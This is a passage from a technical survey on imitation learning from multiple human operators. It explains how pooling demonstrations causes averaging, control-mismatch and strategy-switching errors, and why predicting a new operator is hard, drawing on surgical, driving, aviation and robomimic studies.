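Whether a blend works can also depend on how the computer records actions. Suppose two operators each move an arm with two one-metre links to the point (1, 1). One sets the shoulder to 0° and the elbow to 90°, and the other sets the shoulder to 90° and the elbow to −90°. If the computer records joint angles, the average is 45° at the shoulder and 0° at the elbow, which straightens the arm and puts the hand at about (1.41, 1.41), nearly 60 centimetres from the target. If it records hand positions, both operators' actions are (1, 1) and so is their average.

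Averaging actions seems to do little damage on common robot benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) trained policies that turn random noise into actions, so that different noise can produce different actions in the same state. They then replaced each action with the mean of 64 actions sampled for that state. Success fell from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 80% to 76% at hanging a tool. If the policies had learned separate strategies, averaging should have ruined them.

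That experiment examined only the learned policies, which might have lost a strategy that the demonstrations contained. But Datres and colleagues looked at the demonstrations and estimated an average of at most about 1.07 clusters of actions per state for the block task and at most 1.23 for the kitchen task. Such averages could hide a rare but important fork, since the average would be only 1.05 if one state in twenty offered two choices. Pan and colleagues therefore also examined the states where a fork seemed most likely, such as the point from which the robot can go round the block equally well on either side. They found a single cluster of actions there too. Averaging can destroy a policy, but some other fault must explain most failures on these benchmarks.

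### Controls that no longer match

A policy can avoid averaging by sampling an action from the probabilities it learned, but this creates a new problem if it samples each control separately.

Suppose an aircraft is 40 feet too low. Half of the pilots correct this with the throttle and half with the elevators, and either correction alone raises the aircraft by 40 feet. In the recordings, each control moves half of the time, and exactly one of them moves on every occasion. A policy that draws the two controls independently gets both frequencies right and still produces these outcomes:

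| | Elevators move | Elevators stay still |
|---|---|---|
| **Throttle moves** | 1/4: rises 80 feet | 1/4: rises 40 feet |
| **Throttle stays still** | 1/4: rises 40 feet | 1/4: stays too low |

The policy overcorrects a quarter of the time and does nothing a quarter of the time, although no pilot ever did either. It has learned the product $P(\text{throttle} \mid s)\,P(\text{elevators} \mid s)$ instead of the joint probability $P(\text{throttle}, \text{elevators} \mid s)$. Checking each control separately against the recordings would not reveal the error, because each control's distribution is correct.

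Averaging may work well for holding altitude. Half a throttle correction and half an elevator correction each raise the aircraft by 20 feet, for a total of 40 feet if their effects add. So the averaging policy, which crashes into the obstacle, could hold altitude better than one that samples its controls separately.

A policy that picks the most common setting for each control can perform worse than any of the strategies it learned from. If a third of the pilots correct with only the throttle, a third with only the elevators and a third with only the flaps, each control is left alone in two thirds of the recordings. The policy therefore leaves all three alone and never makes a correction.

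An aircraft that misses one correction usually gets another chance a moment later, but a two-armed robot opening a jar may not. If some operators hold the jar with the left hand and twist the lid with the right, and others do the reverse, a policy that chooses each hand's action independently will sometimes make both hands twist, with neither holding the jar. To avoid this, the policy has to choose the settings of all its controls together.

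### Switching strategy partway through

Even a policy that chooses complete, valid actions can combine them badly over time. Return to the obstacle and suppose that the robot reaches −1 or +1 in ten sideways steps of 0.1. At each step the policy draws "left" or "right" afresh with equal probability. All ten steps agree with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

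In about a quarter of runs, the policy draws five left moves and five right moves, and the robot ends up where it started, facing the obstacle. Even if nine recordings in ten go left, the chance that ten independent draws all agree is only about 35%.

This calculation assumes that the policy's input doesn't show which way the robot has been going, but it often does. Once the robot is well to the left, the only recordings from similar positions come from people who went left, so the policy will probably continue that way. The risk of switching strategies is greatest near the fork, where the strategies still look alike. Action chunks also reduce this risk because the policy makes fewer draws. With two chunks of five steps each, the chance of a consistent path rises to one half.

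Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can represent several strategies and still switch between them in the middle of a task. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a possible example from driving, in which a policy could represent conflicting decisions to turn left or right but was inconsistent when navigating complex city streets without a given route.

However, sticking to one choice isn't always right. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a policy cloned from people piloting a simulated craft. In successful demonstrations, the pilots fired the main engine on 42.3% of steps, so they controlled the thrust by how often they fired. The policy averaged +185.6 points over 20 test runs when it drew each action at random from its learned probabilities, but −190.2 when it always took its most likely action. Because the pilots left the engine off on most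 steps, the policy that always took its most likely action probably left it off when it was needed.

If a pilot fires on 42% of steps, and 42% of operators in a group go left, a learner can see the same probabilities at a single moment. But a policy should redraw its choice frequently to imitate the pilot, and choose a direction once and keep it to imitate an operator from the group. Only the order of actions within whole demonstrations shows which case applies, and plain cloning discards that order.

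### What the recordings leave out

Averaging and switching are easier to compare if one treats the strategy as a hidden variable. Let $z$ stand for the strategy in use, and let $\pi_z(a \mid s)$ be the policy of operators who use it. With unlimited data and no restrictions on its form, a policy trained on everyone's recordings would learn the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,\pi_z(a \mid s).$$

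The weight $P(z \mid s)$ is the share of the recordings in state $s$ that come from strategy $z$. It depends on how often each strategy reaches that state:

$$P(z \mid s) = \frac{P(z)\,d_z(s)}{\sum_{z'} P(z')\,d_{z'}(s)},$$

where $P(z)$ is the strategy's share of all recorded steps and $d_z(s)$ is how often its users are in state $s$. A strategy that half of the operators use may therefore have a weight near one in some states and near zero in others.

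A policy trained with squared error outputs the mean of this mixture. A policy that samples from the mixture instead redraws the strategy $z$ at every step, whereas a real operator chooses once and keeps to that choice. A randomly chosen operator goes left for all ten steps around the obstacle with probability 1/2, but a policy that redraws $z$ at each step does so with probability 1/1,024. A policy that also observes its earlier actions could infer $z$ from them, since a single step to the left rules out every operator who goes right.

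The problem doesn't arise with one consistent operator. A single driver's preferred headway is a constant, which the learner can learn as part of the policy's parameters. When the data come from two drivers with different preferences, the preferred headway varies, and the policy has no input that specifies it. The same is true of reaction delay when the data come from pilots whose delays differ.

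Missing facts about the world are harder to deal with than a missing strategy, which the policy can choose for itself. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses the example of a driver who hears car horns, which a visual log doesn't record. Suppose the driver hears a horn in one of every ten moments that look the same on camera, and brakes at 6 m/s² in that one but not in the others. A policy trained with squared error brakes gently at 0.6 m/s² every time. A policy that samples from the learned distribution of responses brakes hard one time in ten, mostly when there is no horn. Committing to one response doesn't help either, because the driver should brake only when there is a horn.

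Standard imitation methods assume that this doesn't happen. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, note that these methods require a record of everything the expert acted on. They give a test, based on a diagram of causes and effects, for whether imitation is possible without such a record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides the missing information into what the expert observes, such as a horn, and what nobody observes, which can include wind. A gust might move the aircraft and the pilot's hand together, creating a pattern in the log that the pilot never intended.

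How well a policy learns from demonstrations can depend on its input. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, 18 novices teleoperated a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six of them saw the hand as a set of points with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. Policies trained on this group's demonstrations succeeded 46.3% of the time when they received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions, the worst result of the three novice groups. Policies trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 57.3% of the time, the best result of the three, when they instead received the positions of the points on the hand and two points on the mug. The two kinds of policy also had different network designs, so the input may not explain the whole reversal.

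### Fewer examples of each strategy

Some of the harm comes from dividing the data among strategies. A hundred demonstrations of one strategy give a learner a hundred examples of every stage of the task. If the demonstrations are split equally among four strategies, the learner has only 25 examples of each strategy at the stages where they differ. If its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as the error of an average does, the error at those stages is twice as large.

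Mixing strategies harms the policy less when the strategies have more steps in common. For example, operators may reach a nut by four routes but all lower it onto the peg in the same way. The learner still has a hundred examples of lowering the nut, so only its approach to the nut gets worse.

A small minority strategy can do more damage than an even split. Gandhi and colleagues consider a policy trained on one operator's demonstrations, then retrained after a few conflicting demonstrations from a new operator are added. The retrained policy tends to follow the original operator for most of the task but overfits to the new one in a few states, sometimes with catastrophic results. They call this *incongruent overfitting* and say that it affects even policies designed to represent several strategies. In the mixture formula, the new operator's weight is high in these states because the original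 operator rarely visited them. The policy therefore reaches such a state by following the original operator's strategy, then switches to the new operator's.

Averaging makes thin coverage worse by steering the policy into states that no one demonstrated. Operators who pass the obstacle on the left or the right leave no recordings from the space directly in front of it. A policy that averages their actions heads straight for that space, where it has nothing to copy. Its errors then compound, even if it predicted the average action exactly until that point. More demonstrations of the same two routes would not cover that space.

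### The same path at different speeds

Two operators who follow the same path at different speeds can give a learner conflicting actions. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) describes two people who both move a robot through points A, B, C and D while making a sandwich. A fixed-length chunk of actions covers only A to B for the slow operator but A to D for the fast one, so the learner treats one path as two different actions.

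Averaging can fail even when operators follow the same path, if they move at different speeds. Suppose both operators start 30 centimetres from a can, move straight to it and close the gripper on arrival. One moves at 30 centimetres per second and the other at 10. After one second, the fast operator is at the can with the gripper closed, while the slow one has gone 10 centimetres with the gripper open. The average of their chunks puts the hand 20 centimetres along the path, still 10 centimetres from the can, with the gripper already half closed.

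An operator's speed also affects how much their demonstrations count, because longer recordings carry more weight. Here the slow approach takes three times as long as the fast one, so it counts three times as much. The solo test may also penalise the resulting policy, since Guo and colleagues found that policies trained on slow operators' demonstrations are slow too.

Shi and colleagues argue that differences in path are meaningful strategies that a learner should keep, while differences in speed are mostly noise. Their policies improved when they removed much of the variation in speed. This supports their claim about speed, but it doesn't establish their claim about paths, because it doesn't test whether keeping different paths helps. They also recognise that speed is sometimes part of the strategy, as in table tennis, where a slower stroke would send the ball somewhere else. A policy that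 receives the hand's current velocity can often distinguish fast operators from slow ones once they are moving, but not at the start, when every operator's hand is still.

### When variety helps

So far, variety looks like a defect, but a very steady operator's recordings contain few recoveries, and other people's habits can supply them.

Of the two drivers, the one who prefers a three-second headway is rarely half a second behind the leader, so a policy trained only on that driver has few examples to copy at that gap. The driver who prefers one second follows that closely more often. At half a second, the first driver's formula gives braking at 1.25 m/s² and the second's gives 0.25 m/s². Since both drivers brake, any blend of the two does too. Adding the close follower's recordings therefore extends the policy's coverage without teaching it contradictory actions.

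Some developers of large robot models rely on this effect. According to Gao and colleagues, π0's developers first trained it on varied data from many robots, for robustness and recovery, and then on selected demonstrations, for precision. This order makes sense because the first stage covers many situations and the second teaches the model a consistent response to the ones that matter for the task.

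Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, makes the more radical argument that even the actions taken in the same state should vary. Wang analyses the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a policy's average error on new data and on its training data. An upper limit on this gap depends on how strongly the network's parameters depend on the particular recordings it was trained on. When the actions for each input are more spread out, the likelihood changes less sharply as the parameters change, which lowers the limit. Wang also argues that the training algorithm then escapes poor solutions sooner. The paper recommends collecting more varied actions for the same input as well as more varied inputs.

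The obstacle example shows why a small generalisation gap isn't enough. With an even split and plenty of data, the averaging policy has an error of 1 both in training and on new recordings, so its gap is zero, but it crashes every time. Wang accepts that a small gap doesn't guarantee good performance and says the training error must also stay low. But a policy that gives one action per state can't get its error below $4p(1-p)$, and this minimum is highest when the operators split evenly. Wang's argument is therefore more persuasive for policies that can represent several actions, though even they have to avoid switching between strategies.

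Gandhi and colleagues offer a more practical rule. In unfamiliar states, where the existing policy is uncertain, they welcome varied demonstrations. In familiar states, where the policy is confident, they reject actions that differ much from its own. The rule separates variety in the states operators visit from variety in the actions they take there. However, Gao and colleagues cite work by Belkhale and colleagues which found that more varied states need not improve a policy, and the policy may never reach some of those states.

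The amount of data matters too. Suppose a learner wants to copy operator A's action in one state and has $n$ noisy recordings from A, with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging them gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Now add $n$ recordings from operator B, whose typical action differs by $\delta$. The error of the pooled average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \frac{\delta^2}{4}.$$

The first term is smaller than before because there are twice as many recordings. The second is the error added by B's different strategy. Pooling helps as long as $n < 2\sigma^2/\delta^2$. With $\sigma = 1$, it helps until $n$ reaches 50 if $\delta = 0.2$, but only until $n$ reaches 2 if $\delta = 1$. Similar operators are therefore worth pooling when data are scarce, but the benefit disappears as recordings of A accumulate.

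Gandhi and colleagues find conflicts especially troublesome when there are few or moderately many demonstrations, which seems to imply that more data helps. Whether it does depends on the kind of policy. A policy that averages the strategies keeps the $\delta^2/4$ error however much data it receives. A policy that can represent both strategies may learn to separate them if it has enough examples of each, so more data can make a harmful mixture usable. But more data will not supply a cue that nobody recorded, such as a horn, or stop a policy without memory from switching strategies in front of the obstacle.

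## Why is a new operator hard to predict, even from many others?

A policy trained on pooled demonstrations can be wrong about what a new operator will do even if it has learned every operator in its training data perfectly. If ten operators each record a thousand demonstrations, the sample size for predicting an eleventh operator is ten, not ten thousand, because the data contains only ten examples of how people differ.

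### Counting people instead of recordings

Take a single state, and let the action that operator $i$ records there be

$$a = m + u_i + e.$$

Here $m$ is the rule that all operators share, $u_i$ is operator $i$'s deviation from it, and $e$ is random inconsistency. Across the population of operators, $u_i$ has mean zero and variance $U$. The inconsistency $e$ has mean zero and variance $E$, and unlike $u_i$ it changes from one recording to the next.

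Now train a policy on $K$ operators with plenty of data from each. The inconsistency averages out, and the policy learns $m$ plus the average of the $K$ deviations. When it predicts a new operator, the shared rule cancels and three independent errors remain. The new operator's deviation contributes $U$, that person's inconsistency contributes $E$, and the average deviation of the training operators contributes $U/K$:

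$$\text{expected squared error} = E + U\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With $U = 4$ and $E = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Operators in training | Expected squared error on a new operator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 5.04 |
| Unlimited | 5 |

If the policy knew the operator's deviation, the error would be 1. The first ten operators therefore provide most of the improvement that pooling can offer, and the remaining error is still about five times the error for a known operator.

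More recordings from the same people barely reduce the error. With $n$ recordings per operator, the formula gains a term $E/(Kn)$. For ten operators, going from 100 to 1,000 recordings each lowers the error from 5.401 to 5.4001. A hundred operators with ten recordings each give an error of 5.041.

Pooling does better here than it often does in the solo test. A policy that copies one operator has an expected error of 9 on a new person, so averaging ten operators is clearly better. A policy that outputs probabilities can also learn how common each strategy is. But knowing that 60% of people pass an obstacle on the left isn't enough to determine which way the next person will go. Some strategies may also be missing from a small group of operators. If one person in twenty uses a strategy, the chance that none of eight operators uses it is $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

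The formula is generous in treating operators as unrelated. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review, notes that expert surgeons differ in style and that novices who imitate their tutors pick up the differences. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of $U$ come from the teacher and 1 from the person. If ten operators learned from only two teachers, the expected error on a pupil of a third teacher is

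$$1 + 4 + \frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{10} = 6.6,$$

which is about what two or three unrelated operators would give.

The formula also assumes that the new operator comes from the same population as the others. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls a problem in-distribution when the same process generates the training and test data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A new operator can be both. Someone hired from the same flying school as the others is in-distribution when each operator counts as one example. But that person's recordings all share a deviation that the training data may not contain, so they can be out-of-distribution for a policy that treats each recording as a separate example.

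### What a random split conceals

In the example with ten training operators, a held-out-operator test gives an expected error of 5.4. A random split, with every operator in both the training and test data, gives a lower figure even if the policy only learns the average, because each test operator has helped to set that average. The expected error is then

$$E + U\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 4.6.$$

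A more flexible policy may recognise the operator from cues in its input, such as tempo or how the person sets up the scene, and apply what it learned about that person. Its error can then fall towards 1. That figure would suit a hospital that only wants to model its present surgeons, but it would be much too low for a new recruit.

Held-out-operator tests are less precise than the number of recordings suggests. With eight operators, each round trains on seven, and the expected error in the example is 5.57. But the test samples only eight deviations. If these follow a bell curve, the standard error is about 2.4, and longer recordings won't reduce it. Surgical data often come from groups about this small. *Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* found 40 experiments with at least 10 participants, of which only 14 had at least 25. *Evaluating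 the Task Generalization of Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2023) reached 28 people by combining several datasets. It favors testing on users left out of training entirely, because a deployed model will have to work for people it has never seen.

### Surgeons in JIGSAWS

JIGSAWS, a public dataset of surgical exercises, lets researchers compare the two kinds of test directly. Eight surgeons of varying experience used the da Vinci surgical robot to sew, tie knots and pass needles on a practice model. Researchers often use the dataset for gesture recognition, in which a program labels what the surgeon is doing at each moment, such as pushing the needle through tissue. Naming the current action is easier than predicting the next one, but a surgeon's personal style can interfere with both.

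The test on known surgeons has five rounds, each of which leaves out one trial from every surgeon. The test on new surgeons has eight rounds, each of which leaves out all of one surgeon's trials. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* lists the accuracy of early methods on suturing:

| Method | Year | New trial, known surgeon | New surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite-HMM | 2009 | 82.2% | 74.0% |
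| KSVD-SHMM | 2012 | 83.4% | 73.5% |
| MsM-CRF, motion data | 2013 | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| MsM-CRF, video | 2013 | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| SC-CRF, motion data | 2015 | 85.2% | 81.7% |

All the methods did worse on new surgeons, by 3.5 to 14.2 percentage points. For the 2009 method, the share of wrong labels rose from 17.8% to 26.0%. According to the review, models of this type that learn their own sub-gestures from the data can learn ones that only a particular surgeon uses.

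Later methods did much better on new surgeons without training on a larger group. The review lists one from 2019 with 90.2% accuracy. Atoum, Johnston and colleagues (2025) reached 90.3% in *Multi-Modal Gesture Recognition from Video and Surgical Tool Pose Information*. They added measures of how sharply the tool's path bends and twists, which don't depend on the coordinate system, in the hope that these would identify a gesture even when surgeons trace it differently. Such results limit the argument from sample size, because the variance $U$ depends on what the policy observes and what it has to predict. Better inputs can make the same eight people look more alike. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from personal style, because most recent studies test only on surgeons left out of training and so give no figure for known ones.

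Two studies from 2026 report both tests, but for judging a surgeon's skill rather than recognising gestures. In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026), a program sorted videos into novice, intermediate and expert. All twelve versions scored 100% on new trials by known surgeons, and between 75% and 97.3% on new surgeons. The paper explains the perfect scores by how JIGSAWS assigns labels. Each surgeon has one skill label, based on hours of experience, so a program can get the label right by recognising the surgeon, without learning anything about skill. Many of the lower scores are exactly 75% or 87.5%. A program would get these scores by judging every video correctly for six or seven of the eight surgeons and every video wrongly for the rest, so the test in effect had only eight cases.

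Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, predicted an expert's ratings of each trial. They measured success by rank correlation, where 1 means that the predictions put the trials in the same order as the expert's ratings. Their best model on known surgeons, a network that used video frames, scored 0.898, but on new surgeons it fell to 0.568 and ranked sixth out of seven. A similar network with a memory of earlier frames fell only from 0.861 to 0.843. Choosing between the two by their scores on known surgeons would therefore have meant picking the worse one for new surgeons. The size of the drop evidently depends on the model as well as on the people, though with eight surgeons the exact ranking may be partly due to chance.

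### Drivers with recognisable habits

In *Learning and Validation of Human Control Strategies*, an early study of driving, Nechyba (1998) examined how consistent these personal deviations are. Six men in their mid-twenties drove a simulated car over three 20-kilometre roads, as fast as they could without leaving the road. Their average speed per run ranged from about 52 to 75 miles per hour.

To compare two runs, Nechyba cut each into windows of about a third of a second and replaced every window with one of 128 symbols. He then fitted a hidden Markov model to each run. This is a probabilistic model that moves between a few unobserved states and produces a symbol at each step. Let $P_{ij}$ be the typical probability per symbol that the model of run $j$ gives to run $i$. The similarity of runs 1 and 2 is

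$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{P_{12}\,P_{21}}{P_{11}\,P_{22}}}.$$

The measure is 1 when each model fits the other run as well as its own, and close to 0 when neither model fits the other run at all. Suppose one driver brakes in three of ten moments and another in one of ten. The simplest models give braking a probability of 0.3 for the first driver and 0.1 for the second. Then $P_{11} = 0.543$, $P_{22} = 0.722$, $P_{12} = 0.466$ and $P_{21} = 0.643$, so the similarity is 0.87. *Stochastic similarity for validating human control strategy models* (Nechyba and Xu, 1998) presents the measure as a general way to compare people's control behaviour.

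Two runs by the same driver scored between 0.36 and 0.86 for similarity, while runs by different drivers never scored above 0.45. In all 36 comparisons, a run was more like another run by the same driver than like a run by any of the other five. A simpler method that assumed the data followed a bell curve got 9 of the 36 wrong. These results show that a driver's deviation can persist from one road to another, and that a learner has enough information to identify the driver. They don't measure transfer directly, because Nechyba didn't try to predict a driver from the other five.

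The deviations can change over time, however. One of the six drove the same road four times over two days and raised his average speed from 65.9 to 71.9 miles per hour. His first run was slightly more like another man's driving (0.57) than like his own fourth run (0.53). An old recording of a known operator may therefore predict that person less well than the figure of 1 in the example implies.

Nechyba also analysed seven people who were told only to drive safely as they took a minivan from Pittsburgh to a town 50 miles north and back. The measure again matched every return trip to the right driver. But trips by different drivers scored as high as 0.69, and one driver's two trips scored only 0.43. Ordinary traffic may have made these drivers more alike than racing along an empty road would have. This comparison is rough because the minivan data did not include the pedals or the steering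 wheel.

### When the task makes operators alike

Some tasks leave little room for personal strategy. In the 1960s Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied single-axis tracking, in which a pilot sees an error on a display and uses one control to remove it. They found that pilots adapt to the aircraft so that pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way, whatever the aircraft. Their *crossover model* describes the combination as

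$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega},$$

where $Y_p$ describes how the pilot turns errors of frequency $\omega$ into control movements, $Y_c$ describes how the aircraft responds to those movements, and $j$ is the square root of −1. In everyday terms, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to what it was $\tau$ seconds ago. The model applies near the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, above which the pilot's corrections have progressively less effect.

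A pilot has to adapt to the aircraft. If the control sets the aircraft's speed, the pilot can move the control in proportion to the error. If it sets the acceleration, the pilot must also respond to how fast the error is changing, or the aircraft will swing back and forth. A pilot who doesn't adapt loses control, so with practice pilots abandon strategies that differ much from the common form.

Two personal numbers remain, the delay $\tau$ and the strength of correction $\omega_c$, and stability limits these as well. The combination is stable only if

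$$\omega_c\,\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

A pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds must keep $\omega_c$ below about 5.2 per second, or each correction arrives so late that it makes the next error larger. A pilot who corrects very weakly is stable but leaves errors on the display. Skilled pilots therefore fall within a fairly narrow range, and a policy fitted to several of them should predict another quite well. For example, if two pilots have $\omega_c$ of 3 and 4 per second, a policy with 3.5 is close to both and is stable if its delay is below about 0.45 seconds.

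Such agreement depends on the pilot having no information except the current error. Van Paassen, Mulder and Bülthoff point out that realistic tasks usually include targets that a person can predict. They hypothesise that people then also act before an error appears, but little is known about this behaviour. *Modelling Human Control Behaviour with Context-Dependent Markov-Switching Multiple Models* (Murray-Smith, 1998) describes a person controlling the pitch of a simplified helicopter as switching between several simple rules. Under this model, two people could use the same rules but switch between them at different times.

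Operators agree even less when a task has more controls than it needs, because stability requires roughly the right total correction but doesn't determine how pilots divide it between the throttle and the elevators. For the aircraft that is 40 feet too low, the averaging policy is wrong by 20 feet on both controls for every new pilot, but exactly right about the total. Similarly, in a task with several routes, the destination is easier to predict than the path. A policy's score on new operators can therefore depend heavily on whether the experimenter tests its predictions of their control movements or of the results.

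### 126 airline pilots on one approach

A study of airline pilots shows how much operators can vary even in a tightly regulated task. In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) randomly chose 126 pilots from one European airline and had each fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. All had the same instructions, to stay as close as possible to the two radio beams that mark the ideal path, one for left and right and one for height.

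Haslbeck and colleagues compared each pilot's average distance from a beam with the amount of fluctuation around that average. When the fluctuation was larger, the pilot kept correcting, which the researchers called the "optimizer" strategy. When the average distance was larger, the pilot flew smoothly to one side of the beam and tolerated the error, which they called "steady path". When the two were nearly equal, they called the strategy mixed.

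On the left-right beam, 46.0% of the results were optimizer, 40.2% steady path and 13.8% mixed. Someone who had studied all these pilots and always guessed the most common strategy would have been right less than half of the time. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, 64.3% of the results were optimizer, but below 270 feet, 57.9% were steady path. Guessing the most common strategy at each altitude would raise the success rate to about 56%.

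Knowing whether a pilot flies short-haul or long-haul helps only a little in predicting the pilot's strategy. On the height beam, 77.8% of results from short-haul pilots were classified as "optimizer", compared with 56.7% from long-haul pilots. The best guess for both groups is therefore "optimizer", so knowing the group changes how confident the guess should be but doesn't make it right more often. The short-haul pilots had made about sixteen landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two or three. Practice may not explain the whole difference, however, because the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340.

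Haslbeck and colleagues proposed the two strategies in advance and separated them by a ratio, so the counts don't show whether pilots form two distinct groups or lie along a continuum. During the approach, 19 of the 126 pilots changed from optimizer to steady path on both beams. Optimizers stayed closer to the beam in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three differences were statistically significant, all below 270 feet. Some of the variation is therefore in skill level as well as in strategy.

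Above 1,000 feet, 34 of the 126 pilots moved the stick mostly in two directions at once. Below 270 feet, 120 of them did, although instructors recommend correcting one direction at a time. The demands of the task close to the ground seem to have made almost everyone handle the stick in the same way, but their paths along the height beam continued to differ.

### A poor predictor can still drive

A policy that mispredicts new operators can still perform their task. Nechyba found that driving policies could control a car while imitating even their own drivers poorly. He trained two types of smooth neural network on each of four drivers and let them drive a new road. One of the eight networks was unstable. The other seven stayed in control, but their similarity to the driver they had learned from was only between 0.003 and 0.16. Two different people in the same simulator could score as high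 as 0.45, so some of these policies resembled their own driver less than another person did. The main problem was that drivers switched the pedals abruptly, while the networks changed them smoothly. Another type of policy chose each pedal action at random from learned probabilities and scored between 0.45 and 0.58. Nechyba still thought the smooth networks might be the better starting point for controlling a real vehicle, because they were more stable and coped with a wider range of situations. He preferred the random type for imitating people in a simulation or game.

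Other applications need accurate predictions. A program that labels a surgeon's gestures or warns that a driver is behaving unusually only predicts and does not act, and a partner that shares the controls depends at least partly on anticipating the other person. Training on more operators will not reduce such a system's error below the floor of $E + U$. Reducing it further requires information about the particular person, which is why some researchers fit models to individual chess players or adapt a policy from a few examples of someone new.

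Choosing the policy with the lowest error on held-out operators can also select one that performs worse when it acts on its own. Suppose half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that averages them drives straight into the obstacle, yet it will have lower error than a policy that always goes left in any test with enough held-out operators.

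## How much does mixing operators cost in robot learning?

Robotics researchers have mostly used the solo test to measure how much pooling operators' data hurts performance. None of the robot experiments described here tests how well a policy predicts a new operator or works alongside one. Most use simulated arms and a handful of operators, but a simulator can run a policy thousands of times, which is enough to detect fairly small differences.

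### Six operators with three labels

Much of the evidence comes from the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms. Each person recorded 50 demonstrations of tasks such as Square, in which the arm puts a square nut on a rod, and Can, in which it moves a drinks can from one bin to another. A separate dataset has 200 demonstrations of each task by one experienced operator.

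The labels "Better", "Okay" and "Worse" reflect the operators' experience, not their strategies, although Mandlekar and colleagues noted that people can differ in both. The most visible difference is speed, with Square demonstrations averaging about 9 seconds for the Better pair, 13 for the Okay pair and 18 for the Worse pair.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on different parts of the data. These are the success rates on Square for plain behavioural cloning and for a version with a memory of recent steps:

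| Source of demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and Worse pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Each figure is the policy's best rate at any point in training, so all are somewhat optimistic. The six operators' data produced worse policies than the single operator's, even though they included 100 more demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues thought poor demonstrations and multimodality were both likely causes. Their comparison can't separate the two, because going from one experienced operator to six of mixed experience changes both the skill level and the number of operators.

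When the Worse pair's demonstrations were added to the Better pair's, plain cloning succeeded less often, but the policy with memory succeeded more often. This may be because the policy's recent steps show which operator's strategy it has been following.

Recent work with the same data has the same confound. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, trained a policy that averages similar moments from stored demonstrations and then corrects the result. It succeeded 63.2% of the time with 90 Square demonstrations from the Better pair, 32.2% with 90 from all six operators, and 51.6% with 270 from all six. On the easier Can task, the two sets of 90 gave 99.5% and 91.5%, so the drop with a mixed group evidently depends on how hard the task is. In Wang's toy simulation, using six artificial operators of mixed skill instead of a single operator lowered success by 38 to 49 percentage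 points. But the weaker artificial operators were slower and paused more, so this comparison also combines skill with the number of operators.

### How many demonstrations is one worth?

Guo and colleagues measured the difference between operators as a number of demonstrations rather than in percentage points. They used robomimic's two Better operators, B1 and B2, and its two Worse operators, W1 and W2. In their main experiment, they trained 984 policies, each on 10 to 100 demonstrations, and varied the share from each pair of operators. They let each trial run for up to 200 seconds so that they could later apply any shorter time limit.

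The policies had a memory and modeled each action as a mixture of five bell curves, so they could represent several clusters of actions. Any drop in performance from pooling operators' data is therefore not simply the result of the policies being limited to an average action.

The main measure is the *data multiple*, the ratio of the numbers of demonstrations that two training sets need for the same success rate. Let $q$ be the success rate, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $p$ the share from the Worse pair. Guo and colleagues fitted the lines

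$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = c_p + \beta \ln N.$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success. Each value of $p$ has its own constant $c_p$, but all the lines have the same slope $\beta$. A set with Worse share $p$ matches $N$ Better demonstrations when its size is $kN$, where

$$c_p + \beta \ln(kN) = c_0 + \beta \ln N.$$

Solving for the data multiple gives

$$\ln k(p) = \frac{c_0 - c_p}{\beta}.$$

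On Square, with robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, a set from only the Worse pair had a multiple of 1.55. About 62 Worse demonstrations therefore did the work of 40 Better ones. The multiple changed with the time limit:

| Time limit | Square, all Worse | Can, all Worse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

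On Square, the all-Worse policies did worse than the all-Better policies mostly because they ran out of time. The Worse pair's demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as the Better pair's, and the policies reproduced this slowness. With 100 demonstrations, extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds raised the success rate from 35% to 52% for the all-Worse policies, but only from 55% to 57% for the all-Better policies. On Can, extra time closed much less of the gap.

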